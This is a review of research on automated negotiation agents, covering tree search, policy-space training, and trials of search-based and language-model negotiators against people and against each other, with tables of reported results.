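Running hundreds of simulations before every move takes a lot of computation, so some researchers leave out the tree. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), a large tournament of negotiating programs, the "search" agent keeps only the sampling step, because about 1,000 simulations per decision would have been impractical. If a bicycle buyer has bid $340, such an agent might sample possible values for the buyer's limit evenly between $340 and $440. It would then estimate a 40% chance that the buyer accepts $400, and weigh this against what it expects to get by continuing to bargain.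 The agent looks only one reply ahead, so its results are weak evidence about tree search.

### Where the training opponents come from

The strategies in step 2 come from a training loop called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Konicki and colleagues also used to analyse bargaining. The loop starts with one random strategy for each player. In every round, the program simulates games between all its strategies and enters the average payoffs in a table. It then uses a rule to choose a mixture of strategies from the table, trains a best response to this mixture over 10,000 games and adds the response to its strategies. The agents in this project trained for 15 to 20 rounds, according to a short conference version, *Search-Improved Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in General and Negotiation Games* (2023).

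The rule for choosing the mixture matters because it determines whom the next strategy practises against. A Nash equilibrium of the table is an obvious candidate, but earlier work on PSRO had found that new strategies then fitted the current equilibrium too closely. Li and colleagues compared 16 rules. Several of them use the Nash product, the quantity that Nash derived from his conditions for a reasonable agreement. The simplest picks the mixture x that maximises

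(u₁(x) − d₁) · (u₂(x) − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' average payoffs and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement points, both zero in this game. In practice the program maximises the sum of the logarithms of the two gains. The answer is the same, but the sum has no misleading local peaks when the program chooses freely among joint mixtures, so it can find the top by repeatedly taking small steps uphill.

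The Nash product also has a separate use inside the search, in step 5. An ordinary search records the agent's own points. Li and colleagues also tried recording the total of both players' points, a value that penalises inequality, and the product of the two players' points. If the agent is player A in the example and the search records A's points, the split of 7 and 8 is worth 7 and the split of 6 and 10 is worth 6, so the search favours asking for the extra ball. If the search records the product, the same splits are worth 56 and 60, so it favours leaving the ball with B. The tree and the networks can work the same way in both cases, but the second agent is no longer trying to get the most for its principal.

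### Tests between programs

Li and colleagues tested ways of choosing training opponents in another game, Colored Trails. Players stand on a board of coloured squares and hold coloured chips. To move to a neighbouring square, a player gives up a chip of that square's colour. At the end, each player scores 10 points for every chip left over and loses 25 for every square between them and a flag. A red chip is worth 10 points to someone who has no use for it and 25 to someone who needs it to take one more step. If two players each trade a chip they don't need for one they do, both gain 15 points.

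In the version the researchers used, two players each offer a trade to a third, who accepts one offer or neither. The two proposers cannot see each other's chips. The researchers measured how far the results fell short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Five of the top six rules used the Nash product, including the best, which beat the runner-up by 3 points. The team left search out because the game has so few moves. The result is some evidence for using bargaining theory to guide training, but it doesn't show whether search works.

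To test search itself, they returned to Deal or No Deal and trained searching agents against three fixed opponents. One chose its moves at random, another had trained against the random one, and the third had trained in self-play. They compared the searching agents with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard method that trains a network to predict the reward from each move and then plays the highest-rated move without looking ahead. The searching agents needed far fewer training games than DQN to reach a high score. Against the self-play opponent, DQN had not caught up even after 20,000 games.

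The agents' guesses about the opponent's values mattered too. Agents that knew the true values or the exact probabilities did best, and agents that always assumed the same arbitrary values did worst. The trained network was at first about as useful as random guessing, but came close to the ideal as it saw more games. Counting only training games makes search look somewhat more efficient than it is, because a searching agent simulates hundreds of continuations for every move.

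Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison. They had 17 bargaining methods play each other at Deal or No Deal. These included five sets of trained networks, each tested with search during play (200 simulations per move) and without it. They trained each method ten times from different random starting points, since separate runs can settle on different conventions for making offers, as DORA's did in Diplomacy. The table shows the average points in the ten-turn game.

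| How the networks learned | Without search during play | With search during play |
|---|---|---|
| R-NaD, a self-play method earlier used for Stratego | 5.98 | 6.16 |
| Self-play with a newer form of tree search | 5.81 | 6.22 |
| Self-play with AlphaZero-style tree search | 5.57 | 6.07 |
| MAPPO, a common self-play method | 5.60 | 6.04 |
| IDPPO, a variant with separate networks for each player | 5.65 | 6.09 |

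Search helped in every case, by 0.2 to 0.5 points. In a second version of the game, points lost value with delay and the talks had a 12.5% chance of ending each round. Search again helped all five, though the gain for R-NaD was only 0.03. This comparison, like the one between Libratus with and without search, isolates the effect of search, and it is good evidence that search improves bargaining between programs. It is less clear that an agent needs search to bargain well, because R-NaD's networks without search came third out of 17 in both versions on a measure of how well a method does against strong opponents.

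Li and Wellman also included two simple strategies. "Tough" never accepts an offer and always demands the most it can get, while "Soft" accepts every offer. In the ten-turn game, where waiting carries no penalty, Tough averaged 4.0 points and Soft 3.8. When the talks could end early, Tough fell to 2.7 and Soft rose to 4.4.

No people took part in these games. The search inferred what the counterpart was likely to value by assuming that the agent's own network had produced the counterpart's earlier offers. That assumption is exactly right against a copy of the agent, but it may not fit people. For example, a person who opens with a modest demand out of politeness could mislead the search.

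### Five agents and 346 people

Li and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. People first had to pass a short test on the rules, and 71% did. They received $2.50 for taking part and 10 cents for every point they earned. The final sample was 346 people, who each played five games.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of two conditions. In the first, 217 people were in groups of six, and each played the other five members once. In the second, 129 people each played each of five agents once, in random order. Every game had a two-minute limit. The agents waited about ten seconds before each reply, and the instructions called the counterpart "the other player".

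Many comparisons of human and artificial negotiators lack this second condition. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), for example, recruited 216 people for a chip-trading game, but people bargained only with people, and programs only with programs of the same kind. We can compare the groups' earnings from this design, but not learn how people and programs bargain with each other.

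To choose the five agents, the team trained more than 100 and ran a tournament among them. One of the five, which this section will call DQN after its training method, had learned in self-play and never searched. The other four had all trained with tree search:

- **Competitive 1 and Competitive 2** ranked near the top for points earned for themselves. During training, the search behind the first recorded a value that penalises inequality, and the search behind the second recorded the agent's own points.
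- **Cooperative** did best on the joint results of both players.
- **Fair** produced the most equal splits.

The search behind Cooperative and Fair recorded the Nash product, but none of the five agents used it to choose training opponents, even though that rule had done very well in Colored Trails. Cooperative practised equally against all earlier strategies. The other three searching agents used a rule that spreads weight over as many strategies as an equilibrium condition allows.

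The appendix to the 2023 version suggests that only Cooperative and Fair used search both in training and during play. Before each move, they ran the tree search with updated beliefs about their counterpart. The two competitive agents instead drew one of their trained strategies on every turn, favouring those that fitted their own earlier moves, and followed it. According to the settings Li and colleagues list, those strategies simply picked the move that the value network rated highest.

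### What people and agents earned

Human pairs reached a deal in 482 of 483 games (99.8%) and averaged 6.93 points each. Human-agent pairs reached a deal in 526 of 547 games (96.2%). The table gives the average points with 95% confidence intervals and the deal rates that Li and colleagues report for each agent.

| Person's counterpart | Agent's points | Person's points | Average of the two | Deals | Nash product |
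|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | – | 6.93 (6.72–7.14) | 6.93 (6.72–7.14) | 99.8% | 48.0 |
| DQN | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.18 (5.82–6.56) | 96% | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.30 (4.93–5.76) | 90% | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.76 (5.33–6.12) | 92% | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.44 (6.11–6.75) | 100% | 41.4 |
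| Fair | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 6.69 (6.34–7.01) | 100% | 44.2 |

No agent earned as much from people as people earned from each other. DQN came closest with 6.50, and its interval overlaps with the human one, so the gap could be due to chance. The poker program clearly outplayed the best professionals, but no agent here did better than ordinary people who had just learned the rules.

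DQN, the only agent that had never used search in training or in play, earned the most points for itself. Its lead over Cooperative and Fair is small enough to be chance, but the results give someone who wants the most points from a single negotiation no reason to choose a searching agent.

People scored much higher against Fair than against DQN, averaging 7.39 points versus 5.86, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Replacing DQN with Fair would have lowered the score of the agent's principal by about half a point per game and raised the other side's by about one and a half.

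Li and colleagues conclude that Fair and a person did about as well together as two people. The averages, 6.69 for a person and Fair and 6.93 for two people, are close enough that the difference could be chance. The Nash product was 44.2 for a person and Fair, compared with 48.0 for two people who average 6.93 each. Nearly all of that gap comes from the slightly lower total, since splitting the same points evenly would have raised the product only to about 44.8.

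Competitive 1 and Competitive 2 got poor results for both themselves and the people they played. They had ranked near the top of the tournament between programs, but with people they earned less for themselves than the other agents did. Failed deals explain only part of the low scores. Competitive 1 and its counterparts averaged 5.30 points over all games, or about 5.9 in the games that ended in a deal, still a full point less than human pairs. When they agreed, items must often have gone to the player who valued them less, as if A in the example had kept the book and B a hat.

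### Why the fair agent gave so much away

An agent that tries to maximize the Nash product takes both players' points into account, while the person opposite may care only about their own. The result can therefore favor one side, even though the product weights both equally.

Suppose Fair is B in the earlier example, and the person playing A asks for both hats and two balls. That gives the person 8 points and Fair 6, for a product of 48. Fair might estimate that if it refuses, it has a 75% chance of getting the split with the highest product, in which the person gets 6 and Fair 10, and a 25% chance of no deal. Because Fair records the product, it values refusing at 0.75 × 60 = 45, which is less than 48, so it accepts. An agent that recorded its own points would refuse, because 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 is more than 6.

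Now suppose they switch seats and the person, as B, asks for the book and all the balls. This split has the highest product, so Fair accepts at once and gets 6 points while the person gets 10. Fair therefore gets 6 points in both seats, and the person gets 8 in one and 10 in the other.

Li and colleagues offer two possible reasons for Fair's success with people: it used the Nash product, and it trained against opponents with many different strategies. This variety may have made it better prepared for human behaviour. They point to an earlier method, Fictitious Co-Play, which trained an agent with partners of varying skill and produced a good teammate for people in the cooking game Overcooked.

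The trial cannot separate these reasons. Fair and Cooperative both reached a deal in every game, and both recorded the product, trained against a wide range of strategies and apparently searched during play. Competitive 1 chose its training opponents by the same rule as Fair yet did far worse, so variety in training was probably not enough by itself. But it also differed from Fair in what its search recorded and how it chose its moves.

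Cooperative, by contrast, had a lower Nash product with people (41.4) than against a copy of itself (44.5). Li and colleagues suggest that it had learned conventions that only agents shared, which is a milder form of DORA's problem. Fair's product was slightly higher with people, at 44.2 compared with 42.6.

### Why the agent without search earned the most

DQN earned 6.50 points against people, but two copies of DQN playing each other averaged only 4.85 each. Li and colleagues describe DQN's play with people as aggressive, and people seem to have conceded more readily than a second DQN did.

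In matches between agents, two copies of Fair earned about 6.5 points each. When DQN met Fair, their total and their Nash product imply that one side got about 7.0 points and the other 5.5, with DQN presumably getting more. An agent would therefore do better by playing like DQN against Fair, but like Fair against DQN, where being just as aggressive would earn it 4.85 points instead of about 5.5.

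Aggressive bargaining is thus profitable as long as most counterparts are accommodating. A trial like this one would make such an agent look like a good choice for a firm that was the only one using it. If everyone used one, each would earn less than Fair does when it bargains with a copy of itself.

People might also become less accommodating with experience. Each participant bargained with DQN once, for at most two minutes, and could not learn that it usually held out for more. Even a 6-point deal was worth only 60 cents, so refusing an unfair offer cost little, but most people still reached an agreement with DQN.

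### What the trial left out

The analysis excludes games that ran out of time, which made up 15.2% of the games between people and agents and 6.3% of those between people. If all of them counted as failed deals, the deal rate would drop to about 82% with agents and 94% between people. The agents' deliberate pauses may be partly responsible for the timeouts, since five replies with a ten-second wait use up 50 of the 120 seconds. But an agent that keeps making unacceptable offers also uses up time, and excluding its unfinished games would make it look better than it was. Li and colleagues report only the timeout rate for all agents combined, so excluding these games could have changed the agents' ranking.

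The game is also easier than most negotiations because both players know that a worthwhile deal exists. Some split of the pool always gives both of them points, and each knows that the pool is worth ten points to the other and that the other gets nothing without a deal. In the bicycle sale, a refusal may mean that no worthwhile deal exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result shows that some missed sales are unavoidable there, but it does not explain why Competitive 1 failed to agree in one game out of ten.

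Players could communicate only by proposing splits. They could not ask what the other side wanted, explain a refusal or claim to have a better offer elsewhere, so the agents could not lie in words or reassure anyone. Nobody met the same counterpart twice, so DQN could not lose repeat business through its approach, and Fair's generosity earned no goodwill. Li and colleagues warn that their method can produce strategies that are hard to predict and that exploit people in ways users did not intend. They recommend testing by outsiders and a controlled study with people before anyone deploys such an agent.

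The team chose five agents from more than 100 based on games between programs, which turned out to be a poor guide to how the competitive agents would do with people. Some of the agents it left out might have done better than Fair or DQN.

The trial's biggest weakness as a test of search is that it did not compare the same agent with and without search. Li and Wellman made that comparison between programs and found that search consistently helped. With people, DQN differed from Fair in training, opponents and goal as well as in search. Running Fair's networks without tree search against another hundred or so participants would have shown how much the search contributed.

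## Other negotiation experiments with people

A negotiating agent can use search, but it can also compute an equilibrium before the talks begin, learn from practice games, or rely on what a language model has picked up from human writing. Researchers have compared all of these approaches with human negotiators, though not always by having the agents negotiate with people.

### Trading chips under the same conditions

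*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* tested people, language models and a purpose-built statistical agent in a chip-trading game with the same starting conditions. People and programs played in separate groups. Each game has three players, who start with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth $0.50 each to everyone, but each player has a private value, between $0.10 and $1.00, for chips of every other colour. Players take turns proposing a swap of one colour for another, and the other two accept or refuse. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine proposals. The 216 human participants each played two games and were paid in cash the value they gained in one of them.

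The table shows each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained if someone who knew all the values had arranged the trades so that nobody lost.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

No kind of player averaged more than 80%. The differences between people and GPT-4o could be due to chance. Both language models date from 2024. Asking them to draft several proposals before choosing one did not help much.

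The Bayesian agent keeps a probability for every set of values the others might have. For each possible swap, it multiplies its own gain by the chance that at least one of the others would gain too, then proposes the swap with the highest product. Suppose a red chip is worth $0.90 to the agent, and it wants ten of them in exchange for green chips. At the start, it considers every value from $0.10 to $1.00 equally likely for each of the others.

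| Green chips offered for ten red | Agent's gain | Chance that someone accepts | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.00 | 69% | $2.77 |
| 9 | $4.50 | 63% | $2.82 |
| 7 | $5.50 | 48% | $2.63 |

The agent therefore offers nine. If both players refuse, it concludes that a red chip is worth at least $0.45 to each of them, so it has to offer more next time. The agent makes this calculation during play, but it looks only one reply ahead. It does not compute an equilibrium or account for how one trade affects the next.

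The three kinds of player also traded differently. With three colours, people typically swapped equal numbers of chips, and an accepted proposal gained the proposer $1.21 on average. GPT-4o gave up almost 1.8 chips for each one it received and gained only $0.44. The Bayesian agents gained $3.17 per accepted proposal, although the other players often refused their proposals.

Because GPT-4o traded so readily, it also often missed better trades later. For example, a player who gives up nine red chips for nine blue ones has too few red chips left to accept an offer of ten for ten on the next turn. A program that looked several turns ahead could allow for such offers, but the study did not test one.

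The Bayesian agents' high score is weak evidence of how they would do with people, because they earned it playing copies of themselves. Each copy accepted any swap that brought it a gain, as the other copies expected. People sometimes refuse profitable offers they find unfair, as in the ultimatum game.

In a later experiment with the same game, people did receive offers written by AI. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave 243 people access to a prompted language model without a search algorithm. In one game the model suggested proposals, in another it commented on the player's own proposals, and in a third it could take the player's turn. Only the third option clearly raised the groups' total gain, partly because players with the other two often changed or ignored good suggestions. That option also raised non-users' gains by 21.6%. But players decided privately whether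 to use the model, so the results do not show how others would have responded to an offer they knew came from an AI.

### An equilibrium agent in a fishing dispute

Long before language models, researchers learned what can happen when an agent expects people to be perfectly rational. In *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008) built an agent for a simulation based on a 1995 dispute, in which Canada seized a Spanish trawler that was fishing for turbot just outside Canadian waters. In the simulation, the two countries negotiate over the total catch, Canadian subsidies for removing Spanish ships, pollution and trade sanctions. Either side can break off the talks and use force. Both know how many points each outcome is worth to the other, so neither has a hidden reservation price.

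The first version of the agent computed a subgame perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the deadline. It frustrated people in preliminary tests, and the talks often ended without a deal. Kraus (2016) explains in *Human-Agent Decision-making* that the equilibrium agreement stayed the same throughout the talks, so the agent never compromised.

The team then added rules based on how people negotiate. The new agent opened by asking for more than its target and would settle for slightly less. It also assumed that people would keep promises even when nobody could enforce them. If the other side's messages suggested that it was about to end the talks, the agent could end them first. It still computed its target for each stage in advance and did not search during the talks.

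Students in Israel played 15 negotiations against each other and 30 against the agent. As Spain, the agent averaged 808 points, compared with 669 for people in the same role. As Canada, it averaged 554, compared with 595 for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

People did not clearly score lower against the agent than against each other. Those playing Canada averaged 588 points against the agent and 595 against other people, and those playing Spain averaged 731 against the agent and 669 against other people. One reason is that every deal with the agent had Canada pay to remove 20 Spanish ships, the maximum, which benefited both countries. Deals between people removed only 13.5 ships on average, so both sides missed out on points.

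### Replacing the rational opponent

Kraus's group later tested equilibrium agents in several other games, and most of the agents did badly with people. In one game, two players first choose whether to reveal their preferences and then have two rounds of offers. The equilibrium agent scored lower than people. Its first offers were so generous that it gained little when people accepted them, and its last offers were so selfish that people usually refused.

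Another agent, SIGAL, learned from earlier games to predict how people make and answer offers. It used these predictions in a decision tree of possible moves and replies, a small form of search. SIGAL scored higher than both people and the equilibrium agents. This fits the results from Diplomacy, where search worked much better with a model of human play. However, the comparison does not separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of better predictions.

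The equilibrium approach was just as unhelpful in a game where promises could not be enforced. The equilibrium strategy in that game is to break every agreement, and an agent that followed it usually failed to reach its goal. PAL, an agent that predicted how people would respond to offers and how fully they would keep their promises, outscored people in Lebanon, the United States and Israel.

Kraus reports one surprising exception, a game in which two suppliers compete for a customer. An equilibrium agent playing the customer outscored people in the United States, Israel and China, even though it demanded more from the suppliers than human customers did. Kraus suggests that competition made the suppliers more willing to accept.

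As a supplier, however, the equilibrium agent did worse than people. Its strategy assumed that the customer would reach a goal square on the board whenever possible, but human customers sometimes failed to, even when they had all the chips they needed. The researchers therefore estimated the probability of such failures separately for each country, added it to the agent's model, and made the agent more risk-averse. The new version outscored human suppliers in all three countries.

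A model of human behaviour may have to change with the setting, even when the negotiation stays the same. One of the group's agents, KBAgent, which learned from past negotiations, outscored people when both sides composed offers from menus. It did much worse when people could type freely, because they tended to settle one issue at a time while the agent proposed complete deals. Its successor, NegoChat, negotiated issue by issue and scored higher, but partly at the other side's expense. Kraus reports that moving NegoChat to a culture not represented in its data took a lot of time and effort.

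### A used-car seller that searches

A language model might provide some of this knowledge of human habits without new data, because it has learned from a huge amount of human writing. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) used one to guide a tree search. Their agent sells a used car for no less than $12,500 to a buyer who can pay no more than $13,500, and it aims to divide the $1,000 surplus equally.

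On each turn, GPT-3.5 generates five offers that a person might make. This rules out odd prices, such as one specified to the cent, that would make no difference to a solver. The program searches through these offers and the replies to them, using a network trained in self-play to estimate each position's value. GPT-3.5 then puts the chosen offer into words. Because the language model was slow, the researchers allowed only 10 searches per move when the program negotiated with people, far fewer than the tree-search agents for Deal or No Deal had used in training.

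Thirty people each negotiated with this seller and with one that was just GPT-4 with instructions. The searching seller's average price was $13,032, and GPT-4's was $12,702. Shea and Yu describe the searching seller's result as fairer, and it also gave the seller more of the surplus, about $530 instead of about $200. Buyers rated the two sellers almost equally human-like, at 3.9 and 4.0 out of 5. Shea and Yu did not ask in the survey whether buyers would buy from either seller again.

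The prices exclude some failures, because Shea and Yu removed conversations in which their program misread or misstated a price and those in which GPT-4 sold below its limit. They also removed conversations in which a buyer walked away from a profitable deal, all of them with GPT-4. They regarded walking away as irrational or a misunderstanding, but it could also have been a response to the seller's behavior.

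People also did not negotiate with a version of the seller that lacked search. In simulated sales to a GPT-4 buyer, the two sides' gains differed by an average of 12% of the surplus when the seller used search and its value network, and by 36% when it used neither. This is good evidence that these parts helped the program split the surplus more evenly, at least when the buyer was also a program.

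On its last turn, the seller will sell for $12,600 if the buyer has not agreed to more. A single sale would rarely reveal this weakness, but a buyer who had learned of it could wait and take $900 of the $1,000 surplus. Shea and Yu prove that the agent's deals are Nash equilibria, but very uneven splits are also Nash equilibria, as with the ten coins.

### Language models trained by self-play

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to play Deal or No Deal without search. Players could negotiate over books, hats and balls in ordinary English before submitting their final claims. In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the conversations with above-average scores, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times.

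They then tested models from different stages of training in 1,175 conversations with paid participants. In the ordinary game, the model's average score rose from 0.8 points before training to 4.9 at its best. In a cooperative version, where both players receive the total of their points, it rose from 4.6 to 11.6.

Almost all of this improvement came from completing more games. In the ordinary version, the share of games with people that ended in a valid deal rose from 13% to 77%. Among completed games, scores with people did not rise with training. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but apparently not to bargain better. Even after training, about half of its games with people in the ordinary version ended in an outcome that could have been better for one side without being worse for the other.

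Still, the model could cooperate with people after self-play, unlike DORA in Diplomacy. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to adapt too closely to copies of itself. They add that a language model has learned from text by many people, so playing against itself may be more like playing against a varied group.

The method failed in a strictly competitive version, where each player's score is their own points minus the other's. As training went on, the model reached more agreements with itself but not with GPT-4, and in early tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people. The theory behind self-play is strongest for zero-sum games like this one, but it applies to methods that approach an equilibrium, and imitating a few hundred successful conversations is not guaranteed to do that.

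### Predicting a partner's next move

A language model may also predict its counterpart correctly and then ignore the prediction. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play simple two-player games for ten rounds each, without search. GPT-4 scored highest overall and did particularly well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to betray the other.

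In the main version, both players get 8 points per round if they cooperate and 5 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating. Against a program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected in every round after the first and finished with 90 points to the program's 10. It would have scored only 72 if it had forgiven the program. Being unforgiving helped GPT-4 here, but could hurt it in a business relationship with no known end.

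GPT-4 did much worse in a version of Monica and Gary's game, in which players get 10 points for meeting at their own favourite activity, 7 for meeting at the other's and nothing for missing each other. People often solve this problem by taking turns. When GPT-4 played with a program that took turns, it always chose its own favourite, so the two met only every other round. GPT-4 earned 50 points, when it could have earned 85 by taking turns too.

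GPT-4 could predict the pattern correctly from the fifth round when the researchers asked it to, but it did not use the prediction. When they told it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns.

The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this instruction, and told them that the other player might be a person or a program. People who faced the version that predicted first coordinated more often in the second game and scored higher, even though making one prediction is much simpler than searching a tree of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated slightly more often, but people's scores did not clearly change. People were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was human.

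### Dealing with a known AI

People in several of these experiments, like Cicero's opponents, could not be sure whether they were dealing with a program. Telling them could help or hurt the agent. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* cites an ultimatum experiment by Sanfey in which people rejected unfair offers less often when the offers came from a computer, which could allow an agent to make lower offers. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how similar negotiations with AI are to negotiations with people. It proposes keeping an agent's personality the same and varying only whether the counterpart is a human or an AI.

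Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested the effect of labelling players "Human" or "AI". They analysed data from 2,234 people in groups of three. In each round, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. Each player saw the others' labels but did not know their own. All the players were people, whatever their label, so neither search nor any other AI technique affected the results.

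In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled Human. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposal gave the opponent labelled Human an average of 3.3 points and the one labelled AI 2.4. Players labelled AI were also part of the final deal less often, in 83.5% of rounds compared with 88.2%. But about 71% of the gap in earnings came from getting less in the deals they did join, and they earned less even when all three players agreed.

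The gap was £0.15 per round in groups that read that the AI players acted on behalf of a person, and £0.16 in groups that read that they acted independently. A firm that sends an AI to negotiate might therefore face a similar penalty even if everyone knows that the firm will receive the money.

The groups stayed together for ten rounds, so people could have changed how they treated an "AI" that had dealt fairly with them, but the gap did not clearly shrink. This is some evidence that a few good dealings may not overcome the label, although players could not leave their group for new partners. The result may also differ in a sale between two parties, where a buyer who dislikes dealing with an AI has no third player to favour instead.

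## Simulated negotiations between language models, with and without game solvers

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have language models negotiate with each other instead. In most of these simulations, each model decides what to offer as it writes its message. A few systems, such as Cicero and the used-car seller built by Shea and Yu, use an algorithm to pick the strategic move and a language model to put it into words. These systems are the most relevant to whether game-theoretic search carries over, because they apply game-solving methods to ordinary conversation.

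### Turning a conversation into a game

A game solver needs a list of possible moves and a payoff for every outcome, and a conversation comes with neither. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, constructed both for three kinds of dialogue: scheduling a meeting, trading fruit and holding a debate. Their method works like this:

1. Define a small set of moves. A move is an instruction for writing a message, not the message itself. In fruit trading, it sets one of four tones, such as assertive or submissive. In scheduling, it names the day to propose. In debate, it sets a style of argument, which can appeal to logic, to emotion or to the speaker's character.
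2. Build a tree of possible conversations. A language model writes a message for each instruction, the other player replies under each of their own instructions, and so on until they agree or reach the message limit. The model can word the same instruction in several ways, so the tree treats the wording as chance, like the deal of the cards in poker.
3. Estimate the payoffs. At the end of each branch, a language model reads the conversation and works out what each player gained.
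4. Solve the game. Counterfactual regret minimization computes how often each player should choose each instruction.
5. Steer the text. The chosen instruction goes into the language model's prompt, and the model writes the next message accordingly.

The bicycle sale, with its surplus of $100, shows what the solver receives. Suppose each side's language model can get one of two instructions, to concede or to hold firm, and the simulated conversations end with these gains for the seller and the buyer:

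| | Buyer concedes | Buyer holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| Seller concedes | $50, $50 | $20, $80 |
| Seller holds firm | $80, $20 | $0, $0 |

This small game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side holds firm and the other concedes. In the third, each side holds firm 60% of the time, earns $32 on average and loses the sale 36% of the time. Solving the game doesn't show which equilibrium a real buyer has in mind, so the problem of the ten coins also arises once the conversation has been turned into a game.

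The theory behind step 4 is also weaker here than in poker. In general-sum games, the average play of regret-minimizing players converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed strategy chosen in advance.

### What the solver added

Gemp and colleagues used Google's 2023 PaLM 2 models. Over 200 generated games, they compared the solver's strategy with the same language model given no useful instruction. If one of two unaided models switched to the solver's strategy, it gained an average of 0.106 in debates, which are scored either 0 or 1. The gains were 0.037 in scheduling and 0.038 in fruit trading. When both players already followed the solver, switching to any other strategy gained only about a quarter as much.

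This comparison isolates the solver's contribution, as the test of Libratus with and without search did for poker. But the experiments scored each strategy on the same game tree the solver had used, with payoffs estimated by a language model. The solver found better instructions for that game, but the experiments don't show that those instructions would earn more in a conversation outside the tree. They also tested a solver that handles a small game as a whole, rather than a program that searches again before each message.

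The team checked the model's payoff estimates against the true payoffs in 1,000 generated scenarios for each of three types of ending, in which the players agreed, refused or ran out of messages. The larger PaLM 2 model's average error was often below 10% of the possible range. However, the test conversations were two messages long and followed a template that spelled out the trade, whereas people often leave the terms vague.

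A solver that carefully balances its instructions also loses some of the benefit if the text does not reflect them. In debate, a separate model read 100 messages and identified the intended style as the most likely one in 75 of them.

### Other ways to separate strategy from wording

Negotiation agents had separate components for choosing a move and putting it into words before large language models existed. In 2018, He and colleagues built an agent of this kind to haggle over second-hand goods from Craigslist. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, point out that such designs had limited linguistic flexibility, which language models now provide. They also describe FishBargain, a 2025 agent with separate components for extracting prices from the conversation, planning and writing. Its developers tested it with real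 sellers on the Chinese resale site Xianyu. A planning component need not look ahead through offers and replies, so such a design is not by itself evidence for search.

Hua and colleagues (2024) had the language model do the calculation itself, following a method given in the prompt. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), the prompts guide the model towards computing a Nash equilibrium, and this made its choices substantially more rational than unguided prompting did. The method also improved results in Deal or No Deal, according to *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026). However, a model can make mistakes in following the method that a solver would not make.

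Albayaydh and Zhao tested more modest software, which fixes the form of offers and checks each message against the negotiation's rules before delivering it, but does not choose the offers. They ran 30 negotiations per condition with each of two language models. In free conversation, about 97% of negotiations succeeded with one model and 93% with the other. With structured offers, both models reached 100%, a difference of only one or two negotiations out of 30. Checking the messages also made the outcomes less variable.

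### Wrong payoffs and unexpected counterparts

A solver can calculate correctly and still give bad advice if the payoff estimates it uses are wrong. In the bicycle game, suppose the language model that estimates payoffs predicts that two firm negotiators will usually reach a deal, and so values that outcome at $30 each instead of zero. The seller then appears to earn more by holding firm than by conceding, both when the buyer holds firm ($30 instead of $20) and when the buyer concedes ($80 instead of $50), so the solver always recommends holding firm. If the real buyer holds firm 80% of the time, a seller who follows this advice earns $16 on average, compared with $26 for always conceding.

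Correcting the payoffs does not fully solve the problem. In the equilibrium where each side holds firm 60% of the time, the seller earns $32 on average, but only if the buyer also follows the equilibrium strategy. Against the buyer who holds firm 80% of the time, the seller earns $20 with the same strategy. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy would have guaranteed the seller at least the equilibrium payoff on average, however the buyer played.

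Language models do not always follow the equilibrium even when it is simple. Albayaydh and Zhao had two models bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid one's true valuation whatever the others do. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually came close but bid its exact valuation only once. These deviations did little harm because the item still always went to the bidder who valued it most, but bargaining has no strategy that is best whatever the other side does.

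In longer negotiations, the program also has to estimate what a half-finished deal is worth. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, using programs without language models. In their games, several parties make binding commitments one deal at a time, and some of the games come from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. The programs had everyone's exact payoffs. The main planning programs differed only in how they predicted the rest of the talks.

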